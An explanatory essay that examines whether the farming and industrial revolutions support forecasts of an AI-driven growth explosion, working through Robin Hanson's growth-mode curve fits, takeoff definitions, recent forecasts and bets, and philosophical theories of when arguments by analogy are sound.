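# When Past Economic Transitions Count as Evidence About AI Takeoff

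## What are the past transitions, and what are they said to show about AI?

For most of the human past, people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, and the world economy grew faster after each. Some forecasters reason from these two accelerations that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring another. Others accept the history but reject the forecast, either because they think AI lacks whatever caused the earlier accelerations or because they doubt that anyone can learn much from two examples.

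### Three economies and how fast they grew

A foraging group lives on wild plants and animals, so a given territory feeds few people. Farmers raise domesticated plants and animals, which feed many more people on the same land. Industrial economies add machines, fossil fuels and organised science, and most of their workers do not grow food.

The three can be compared by world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Nobody recorded this for most of history, so it has to be estimated. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so an estimate of population is nearly an estimate of output. For 10,000 BCE, multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion.

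That last figure was twice the figure for 2000. If output doubles in 19 years at a constant growth rate g, then (1 + g)^19 = 2, and g is about 0.037, or 3.7 percent a year. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For low rates, it is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, and 70 / 3.7 is about 19 years. World product doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019. These doublings took nearly 800 years on average, but the most recent took 19 years.

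A growth mode is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant rate. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to fit such modes to the data in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He estimated a doubling time of a little over 200,000 years for foragers, about 900 years for farmers and about 15 years for the recent industrial economy, or annual growth of roughly 0.0003, 0.08 and 4.7 percent. The estimates for the distant past are very rough, but the gaps between the modes are so wide that even large errors would not change their order.

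In the farming era, extra output mostly supported a larger population, and the typical person got little richer. In the industrial era, output has grown faster than population. Output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by Open Philanthropy analyst Tom Davidson. Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

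Not everyone thinks "modes" is the right description. *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the industrial phase is much shorter and faster than the earlier ones, but leaves open whether a new mode began or a single process of acceleration continued. The word "transition", which refers to the change from one growth mode to a faster one, already suggests that a new mode began.

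### What an AI takeoff would be

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI raises the pace of economic growth or technical progress far above its present level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, objects that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous.

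The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids the ambiguity. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. The test depends on the order of the doublings, not their dates. If annual growth climbs from 4 percent to 20 percent, stays there for four years and later reaches 100 percent, the takeoff is slow. If growth stays near 4 percent, rises to 10 percent for a year and then jumps to 100 percent, the takeoff is fast.

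Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since a doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, about five times the average pace between 2000 and 2019. Christiano expects this slow version, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

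Other writers define takeoff by technical progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably compress a century of such progress into less than a decade. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive work as humans, the combined total will grow much faster than before. They expect mathematics and simulation to speed up more than drug development, where experiments take time.

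Technical progress and economic growth need not speed up together. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They treat 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would still double an economy in 15 years.

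### The argument from history

In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to an online list, wrote that "if history is a guide" the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years. Spelled out and applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. World product has grown through a small number of modes, each with a roughly steady doubling time.
2. Twice, with farming and with industry, the world economy passed into a mode many times faster than the one before.
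3. No fundamental limit makes the industrial mode the fastest one possible.
4. The next transition will resemble the earlier ones, both in how much the economy grows before it begins and in how much faster the new mode is.
5. AI is the likeliest cause of the next transition.

Therefore AI will probably bring a much faster growth mode, at a date and a speed that forecasters can estimate from the earlier transitions.

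Hanson acknowledges that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode exists. He also acknowledges that he is assuming future transitions will resemble past ones. His argument depends most on this assumption, because without it the numbers from past transitions can't be used to predict future ones.

The claim that AI will cause the next transition has to rest on knowledge of AI itself, because a series of world product since the Stone Age can't identify computers as the next cause. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion, and Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years. A reader could accept all the claims about growth modes and still think that AI belongs to the industrial mode, as electricity does.

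A more cautious version of the argument uses neither the modes nor the numbers. Davidson's report, published by what is now Coefficient Giving, calls it an ignorance perspective. On this view, nobody fully understands why growth rose over the long run or why it has been steady since 1900, but the fact that it rose a great deal is alone a reason to give some probability to growth rising again.

### Five conclusions that people draw

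The argument's conclusion packs together several claims, and the same piece of history can support one of them and be useless for another.

The most modest claim is that a faster mode of growth is possible. Anyone who thinks world growth cannot rise manyfold has to explain how it did so before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* claims little more than this. It concludes that extrapolation from history is consistent with extreme increases in growth, although growth over the last half-century has lagged well behind the long-run trend. Little of the current debate is about whether such growth is possible. Moll and Imas grant that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single-digit rates, and that a textbook model produces explosive growth if machines replace labour.

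It is much harder to say when the change would come. Hanson's message gave a window of about 50 years. Roodman fits a single accelerating curve instead of separate modes. His median date for the curve going to infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years. He interprets the infinity as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. A faster mode could be possible, even likely, even if both estimates are badly wrong. Moll and Imas object only to the timing, and decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

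Evidence that growth will speed up does very little to establish by how much. Davidson's report counts anything above 30 percent a year as explosive, which means a doubling in under three years. Hanson's 1998 message allowed doubling times from one month to four years, and the revised paper lowered the minimum to about two weeks. That range runs from growth of about 19 percent a year to growth of some 67-million-fold a year.

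How abruptly growth speeds up is separate from how fast it finally becomes, since it could climb to the same level over fifty years or over three. Christiano's test addresses only the abruptness. On Hanson's reading, the transition to farming was sharp because farming competed with foraging for land and labour and largely replaced it, while the transition to industry was gradual because industry and farming each helped the other grow. Even the transition to farming was sharp only by the standards of an economy that took centuries to double.

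Finally, people use history to say who would gain. World product is a total, so it does not show whether most people prosper or only a few grow rich. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the United States to 2030. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The gap between countries could also widen. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that the gains would go to whoever owns the robots, and that hundreds of millions of people in poor countries could lag behind. The industrial past may well hold lessons about who gains, but they lie in the history of wages, property and empire rather than in growth rates.

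### Two ways to forecast, and a bet

In an argument by analogy, we reason from a case we know, called the source (here, the coming of farming or industry), to one we know less about, called the target (here, an AI takeoff). Philosophers have theories of when such reasoning is sound. Forecasters more often speak of a reference class, the set of past cases they use to find a base rate, which is how often a given outcome occurred in that set.

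Forecasters take the outside view when they set aside the particulars of a case and look at how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Hanson does this when he treats the size of each earlier speed-up as a sample of how large the next may be. Korinek and colleagues take the inside view, which starts from the particulars. They assume a pace at which AI automates cognitive work, then calculate the effects on output, wages and unemployment.

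Forecasters who take the outside view must still choose which past events to compare AI with, even if this approach sounds humbler than the inside view. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a sceptical comment published in December, compares the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues with the spread of broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. A forecaster who groups AI with broadband will expect an effect of roughly that size, while one who groups it with farming and industry will expect growth to multiply.

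This choice matters more in late 2026 because the forecasts now concern the next few years and are far apart. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and an Anthropic researcher on economies that double within the 2030s. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that almost all economists expect an effect below 3 percent a year. Debate has not closed the gap. In a 2022 tournament, 89 forecasters with strong track records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among forecasters and 25 percent among experts. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' did not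 change. Asterisk attributes the stalemate to starting beliefs, and people use arguments from history to set a starting belief about growth.

In August 2026 some of the disputants made a bet, with terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. The comparison is with a past peak so that a rebound from recession alone does not count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and one other, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The threshold is high by modern standards, but an economy growing at 15 percent a year takes about five years to double, which is slower than the pace in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

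Hanson seems to have joined the bet on the side against fast growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) names him on that side, though the stakes it gives do not match those in the August document and may belong to a later wager. Such a bet would not contradict the 1998 argument. Fifty years from then is 2048, and a person can expect a far faster growth mode eventually while betting that it will not show up in American output by 2033.

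## How does the growth-mode model turn history into a forecast?

Hanson fitted curves to an estimated history of world product and used them to estimate how long each growth mode lasted and how much faster the next one was. A single division then gives the forecast of a two-week doubling time. Most of the important choices come earlier, in selecting the data and the type of curve.

### Fifty-four numbers

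Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, running from two million BCE to 2000. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits him as the first to study output over such a span, where others had studied population. Most of the estimates come from the economist Brad De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) multiplied population by income per person, as Roodman later did. The income estimates De Long used began in 1820, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth. He relied on a pattern from 1820 to the Second World War, when world population grew one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of average income.

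The method gives world product of $0.37 billion in 10,000 BCE, about a quarter of Roodman's figure. The gap is mostly due to an adjustment for new goods. De Long judged that three-quarters of world spending now goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four, a step he called "somewhat arbitrary". The adjustment also raises the growth rate that Hanson's curves have to match. World product doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and 2000 in De Long's preferred series, compared with about every 18 years without the adjustment.

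For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The model therefore depends on these two estimates for almost the entire foraging era.

### Adding exponentials together

A quantity with a constant doubling time follows an exponential curve. Hanson first modelled world product W at time t as a sum of such curves:

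W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each A sets the size of its term at a chosen starting date. A term with a short doubling time can be negligible for millennia and eventually outgrow all the others. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 2000.

With four terms, the average error was 1.8 percent, and the doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The best hyperbola, a single accelerating curve like Roodman's, had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004. But Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903. He suspected it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too sudden.

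### Letting some transitions be slower

He therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists use to describe how easily one input can stand in for another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y the new one. If the power a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. As a rises, C approaches the larger of the two, so the transition becomes instant. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow. Hanson reads farming as a rival to foraging because the power for that transition is above 1, and he reads industry and farming as helping each other because the power for theirs is below 1. To join three modes, he combined foraging with farming and then combined the result with industry.

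The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x, the old economy, and y, the new one. The weight on y is y^a / (x^a + y^a), which is one half when x and y are equal. The power a determines how fast this weight changes as y grows relative to x. With the fitted value for farming, the weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in under three doublings of y relative to x, or about 2,400 years. With the value for industry, the same rise takes far more doublings, about 67, but less time, about 430 years.

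The CES fit gave these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 2^7.3 (about 160 times, over animal brains) | 8.9 doublings | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2^7.9 (about 240 times) | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 2^7.2 (about 150 times) | over 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

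The row for industry puzzled the programmer Hal Finney, who had read a draft. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, asked whether farming could still outweigh industry, and doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson (2000), replying under the same title, explained that in the middle of a transition growth is only half as fast as it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time is consistent with a 6.3-year mode. He later partly conceded the point about farming. If the new mode overtakes the old only in 2020, much of the non-farming economy has to count as part of the "old" mode, and the labels "farming" and "industry" can't be taken literally.

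The fitted growth rate therefore keeps rising even if no further mode ever arrives, reaching 5 to 6 percent a year by 2020 and eventually almost 12 percent. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 was about 3.7 percent a year.

The CES fit was only slightly better than the four-term sum. Its average error was 1.7 percent, and its total squared error was 8.5 percent smaller with the same number of free parameters. Roodman, commenting in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, objects that Hanson never tested the quality of fit systematically. Without a stated assumption about how the errors should behave, nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another. Hanson noticed that his main errors came in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors therefore tend to have the same sign, so the 54 data points hold less information than 54 independent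 ones would.

### How fast, and how abrupt

To forecast the next transition from the table, Hanson assumed that every transition draws its speed-up, and the amount of growth that comes before it, from "the same constant-in-time distributions". Past values can then be treated as samples from the distributions that will produce the next ones. Fitting the curves does not establish this assumption. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts the result as a reasonable best guess but finds no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern.

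If we grant the premise, we get the forecast by dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by 2^7.2, 2^7.3 and 2^7.9, which gives about 2.2, 2.1 and 1.4 weeks. Hanson gave 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks, and the small differences come from rounding. He remarked on how precise the estimate seemed.

The forecast's precision depends on the choice of curve. In the four-term sum, the current doubling time is 15 years and the earlier speed-ups are factors of 2^7.2, 2^8.1, 2^3.9 and 2^1.9. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives forecast doubling times of about 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years. The longest is about 160 times the shortest CES figure, although the two curves fit the past almost equally well.

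The forecast also depends on the prehistoric data. The March 2000 draft, whose tables Finney quoted, had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years. The speed-up between them was only about tenfold, and another speed-up of that size would imply a next doubling time of about seven months. Hanson had replaced the old population figures by April, when he announced a revision. The farming and industrial doubling times barely changed, but the tenfold speed-up disappeared. The close agreement among the three speed-ups is therefore partly a product of that revision.

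Hanson's wording changed too. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. In the October version he wrote "could see", and he concluded in the abstract that history "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. The predicted doubling time became slightly shorter, from "perhaps as short as two weeks" to "roughly two weeks or less".

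A later restatement shows how easily the two industrial doubling times can be confused. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson started from an economy that doubles every 15 years, applied a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and got a new doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits a starting point of 6.3 years.

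The CES power can also be used to forecast how abrupt the next transition would be. If it were as gradual as the industrial one, it would again take about 67 doublings to go from 10 to 90 percent, but at 2.3 weeks each these would take only three years. *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Finney, 2004) reposted an essay in which Hanson described such a path, with growth of 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 150 percent in 2045. This is narrowly a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output falls just short of doubling over the four years to 2044 and then more than doubles in 2045.

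### When

To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that a mode ends once it has produced as many doublings of world product as earlier modes did. Foraging produced 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had produced about 9.2 by 2000, which is 0.3 more than foraging and 1.6 more than farming. At 15 years per doubling, industry matched foraging in about 1996 and farming in 1976. Hanson reported both dates, and both had passed without a new mode.

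Hanson then tried counting how many times each mode's term doubled while it was the largest. In the CES fit, industry's term becomes the largest only in 2020, so the count starts then. Adding 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each gives roughly 2068 or 2076. He reported 2067 and 2075. Changing the counting rule moved the forecast by 80 to 90 years, without any new evidence about the world.

The four-term sum gave three more dates, 1963, 2032 and 2066. Using brain evolution as a further case, Hanson got 2072, 2120 or 2162, depending on the curve and the rule. The ten dates span two centuries, and three were already in the past. They are compatible with a transition this century but give little indication of which decade.

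### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked his curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. The four-term sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, and the actual factor was 37. The CES fit predicted only 22, mainly because it had industry overtaking farming in 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated the industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

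The sum's near-perfect score deserves some caution because the factor of 37 includes De Long's adjustment for new goods. Without that adjustment, world product grew about 19-fold over the century. Hanson preferred the CES fit instead of the sum, and that fit, which gives the two-week doubling time, missed by a wide margin.

The industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the test shows whether the curves can follow a transition that has started, while the forecast concerns one that has not. Predicting industry from inside the farming era would be a closer parallel, and the table has enough data for a rough attempt. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about 4 or 6 years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, though less close to the 15 years that economists observed. The predicted timing is poor. If farming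 had lasted as many doublings as foraging, industry would have overtaken it around the year 3200, and if farming had lasted as many as brain growth, not until almost the year 10,000. This exercise uses doubling times that nobody in 1700 knew, but its result is consistent with Hanson's own judgment that the dates are the weaker part.

### Two transitions, or three, or five

The CES fit to world product gives two speed-ups, one for each transition. They are not independent, because both are calculated from the farming doubling time of 909 years. The first is 224,000 divided by 909, or about 250, and the second is 909 divided by 6.3, or about 145. If the actual farming doubling time were 600 years, the speed-ups would be about 370 and 95.

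Hanson found a third case in the evolution of animal brains. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, some 16 times since animals became common in the fossil record. Foragers then multiplied about 150 times as fast. Hanson included brains because he reasoned that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. He conceded that brain size is not obviously a kind of world product.

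The choice of brain size has little effect on the forecast of speed but a considerable effect on the forecast of timing. If Hanson had used the mass of the largest animal, which also grew, this era would have had about 8 doublings instead of 16. The third case would then have implied, like the other two, that the next transition was overdue.

The list of eras also changed. In the 2004 essay, Hanson put the expansion of the universe before brains, with distances between galaxies doubling every ten billion years. Brains grew about 300 times as fast, which fits the pattern. A later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, instead puts the growth of genomes before brains, with genomes doubling about every half billion years. Brains grew only about 17 times as fast as that, well outside the usual range. Choosing a different quantity to represent an era can make the pattern look tighter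 or looser, so these extra cases add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Hanson also admits, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

### From a new mode to AI

The fitted curves don't show what caused growth to change, so Hanson had to look elsewhere for a cause. In his general picture, a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. His post *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes a model in which human culture takes off once people live densely enough for groups to copy skills from each other faster than isolated groups lose them. But almost any innovation could depend on reaching such a threshold. In the 2004 essay, he wrote that we do not know exactly what made growth rates change in the past.

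He suggested looking for the next mode in something small that is already doubling at the new pace, because a new mode may grow at its own fast rate inside the old economy long before it shows up in the totals. For industry, his candidate was science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World product took around a century to double at that time. The obvious candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, but its doubling time of one to two years is at least 20 times longer than the CES forecast requires.

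His main argument for AI is based on each input's share of spending. Making an input cheaper can save at most what we now pay for it, and farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under 10 percent of American output. Wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaced human labour would affect much more of the economy than one that replaced oil.

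Cheap labour alone might raise output once without changing the growth rate. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives a reason to expect lasting faster growth. Factories can already double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but capital is of little use without workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would rise in proportion to capital, and the economy could use that output to build more capital and more substitutes. Hanson says standard growth theory then allows a doubling time of about a month, which is close to what the growth-mode model forecasts.

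In the same post Hanson rejects a more popular argument for the same conclusion, the "intelligence explosion", in which smarter machines design still smarter machines. He says that thousands of factors matter for growth, so there are millions of possible feedback loops among them, and only about five have ever changed the growth rate so much. Being able to imagine a loop is therefore poor evidence that it will be the next to do so. His own proposal also describes a feedback loop, so it needs support from the economic argument about labour and capital. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on fitting curves to past growth.

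Finney raised a difficulty from another of Hanson's essays, in which Hanson thought it unlikely that a single new technology could quickly push the economy into very fast growth, since the world takes so long to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. In the abstract of a 1998 article, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson wrote that the technology would have to improve almost all forms of capital and investment. A machine that could do nearly every job might meet this condition, but one that did only some jobs well might not.

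The date of AI also needs separate evidence. In 2004 Hanson thought that ordinary AI software might take centuries, and he put more hope in "uploads", detailed computer simulations of scanned human brains, which he expected within about half a century. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, arguing that innovation usually arrives gradually and that the boom of that time resembled earlier ones. An arrival after 2119 would be later than nearly all the dates he had derived from growth modes. Progress in AI since 2019 is a reason to revise his 2019 estimate, but it does not change the growth-mode dates.

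## What must hold for an argument by analogy to support its conclusion?

Hanson's two-week forecast is an argument by analogy, from farming and industry to a growth mode nobody has seen. Such arguments have a mixed record. Galileo used one to infer correctly that the moon has mountains, and later observers used one to infer mistakenly that Mars has canals. Philosophers have never agreed on a rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones, but most now focus on what connects the features of the known case to each other.

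### The form of the argument

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their ability to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Researchers had previously seen this only with morphine, whose chemical structure is similar to meperidine's. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The philosopher Paul Bartha uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. Bartha has his own theory of analogy, so he has a stake in how the entry judges rival theories.

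The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Schaumann's looks like this:

| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Has a certain chemical structure | Has a similar structure |
| Positive analogy | Curls the tails of mice | Curls the tails of mice |
| Negative analogy | Comes from the opium poppy | Comes from a laboratory |
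| Neutral analogy | Relieves pain | Unknown in 1934 |

The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. To argue by analogy is to pick one of these features, here pain relief, and conclude that the target has it too.

Horizontal relations run across the table and are similarities or differences between the cases, such as the similarity between the two drugs' structures. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single case. In the morphine column, the important vertical relation is whatever connects the drug's structure and its effect on tails to its effect on pain. Schaumann was guessing that the same connection held for the other drug.

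### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious way to judge such a table is to count its rows. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. By his formula, two things that agree in nine properties out of ten have a 0.9 probability of agreeing in any other. He required only that we know a good deal about both things, so he dismissed the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that the other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

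Mill's ratio depends on how we divide up the properties. In the table above, the two drugs agree in structure and in their effect on tails but differ in origin, so the ratio is two out of three, or 0.67. If we split structure into four shared features, the ratio rises to five out of six, or 0.83, though we have learned nothing new about either drug. The economist Roy Harrod later treated the known properties as a random sample, but nobody picks them at random. Bartha points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people list similarities if they favour an analogy and differences if they oppose it.

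Some similarities should give no support to an argument by analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of congruent line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to become even slightly more confident that congruent line segments are too.

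Davies and Russell's *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* compares two inferences about robins. Suppose we examine a red robin whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak is scratched. We would readily infer that the next red robin also has legs longer than its beak, but not that its beak is scratched. The two birds are equally similar in both inferences, so something other than the amount of similarity must make one inference better.

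It may not make sense to ask how similar two things are overall. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) builds on W. V. Quine's argument that if any set of objects counts as a property, then any two objects share as many properties as any other two. An apple is like a pear in being a fruit and like a tennis ball in being round, and neither likeness is more real than the other. The paper concludes that two things are similar only with respect to some chosen property or range of properties. If so, we can't say whether AI is like the steam engine until we specify which feature of the steam engine matters and what we are supposed to infer from it.

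### Hesse: causes and essential differences

Hesse accepted an argument by analogy only if it met three conditions. First, the source and target must share observable properties, so that the comparison does not rest on mathematical form alone. Second, the shared properties must be causally related in the source to the property we infer in the target, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. Third, we must not have found that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

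Schaumann's argument meets these conditions fairly well. The curled tail is an observable similarity. Morphine might well cause both the curled tail and the pain relief through a single action on the body, even though the curled tail does not itself relieve pain. The difference in origin looks inessential, since a molecule's effects do not depend on whether it came from a poppy.

A famous analogy in physics failed because of an essential difference. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. The theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, meaning that none of it appears or disappears as it flows. Hesse argued that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

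All three conditions are too strict. The causal condition would have ruled out an excellent prediction by Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 he listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path, the noise it makes and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the electrical fluid, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning, and he called for an experiment to test this. He knew that the electrical fluid had the twelve properties and was attracted to points, but he knew of no causal connection between them.

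The condition on essential differences fails for another reason. Nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what conclusion the analogy is meant to support. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The guess is reasonable even though a rectangle has two dimensions and a box has three, a difference that seems essential and would matter a great deal to some other conclusions about boxes.

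The condition on observable similarity is harder to assess. Walliser and colleagues mention a "traffic law" under which traffic between two towns rises with their populations and falls with distance, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. The resemblance doesn't explain why people travel. Two quantities can follow similar equations for unrelated reasons, which matters when the evidence consists of growth curves. However, the philosopher Mark Steiner argued that physicists had repeatedly made successful guesses from mathematical form alone, as Schrödinger did with an equation in quantum mechanics. Bartha responds that such reasoning usually has several steps, at least one of which has a physical basis, but he also reports a later counterexample in which the reasoning seems to have been purely formal.

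Hesse's account is still a clear advance on Mill's. It allows that two cases can share many features that give no support to the conclusion. But readers must decide for themselves what counts as "causal" or "essential", and Hesse listed several competing theories of causation without saying which to use.

### Gentner: shared structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that a good analogy matches relations instead of individual features. Electricity in a wire and water in a pipe look nothing alike, but they obey equations of the same form:

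voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow × a constant

If we match voltage with pressure and current with flow, we can use what we know about pipes to infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current. According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, an analogy is better the more its matched parts belong to a single system connected by relations such as cause. She called this property systematicity. It depends on how the facts are connected, not on what they are about, so a computer program can score it.

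The main counterexample to judging an analogy by a score for shared structure concerns life on Mars. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is the better structural match for Antarctica. But cold makes life less likely, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so ancient Mars was probably the better place for life. The score is misleading here because the shared cold raises it, even though cold is an obstacle to life.

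Gentner's theory has since changed in a way that avoids this problem. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes systematicity as a preference people have when choosing which similarities to focus on. Judging the resulting inference is a separate step. The inference must fit the matched structure and not contradict what we know about the target, and it should be relevant to any goal we are pursuing. A mismatch between structure and support is no longer an objection to the theory, but it also explains much less about how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion.

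In a 2015 experiment, psychologists gave people scenarios analogous to scenes from popular films they had seen and asked them to think of a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of participants used the film, compared with 30 percent when it did not. People find it hard to think of cases that share only a deeper structure, so the ease with which a past episode comes to mind is weak evidence that it is the right comparison.

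### Bartha: a connection that could carry over

Bartha's theory, which he calls the articulation model, begins with the vertical relations. It requires a good argument by analogy to meet two conditions. The first, prior association, is that the source has a clear connection between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second, potential for generalization, is that we have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A critical difference, meaning one that affects a feature on which the prior association depends, would rule out the potential for generalization.

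The connection can be causal, but Bartha also accepts logical proofs, explanations and statistical correlations, so Franklin's argument is allowed. The rectangle example shows the procedure most clearly because its prior association is a short proof. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y = c for some constant c. The area is x(c − x), and its derivative is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. The other side is then also c/2, so the largest rectangle is a square.

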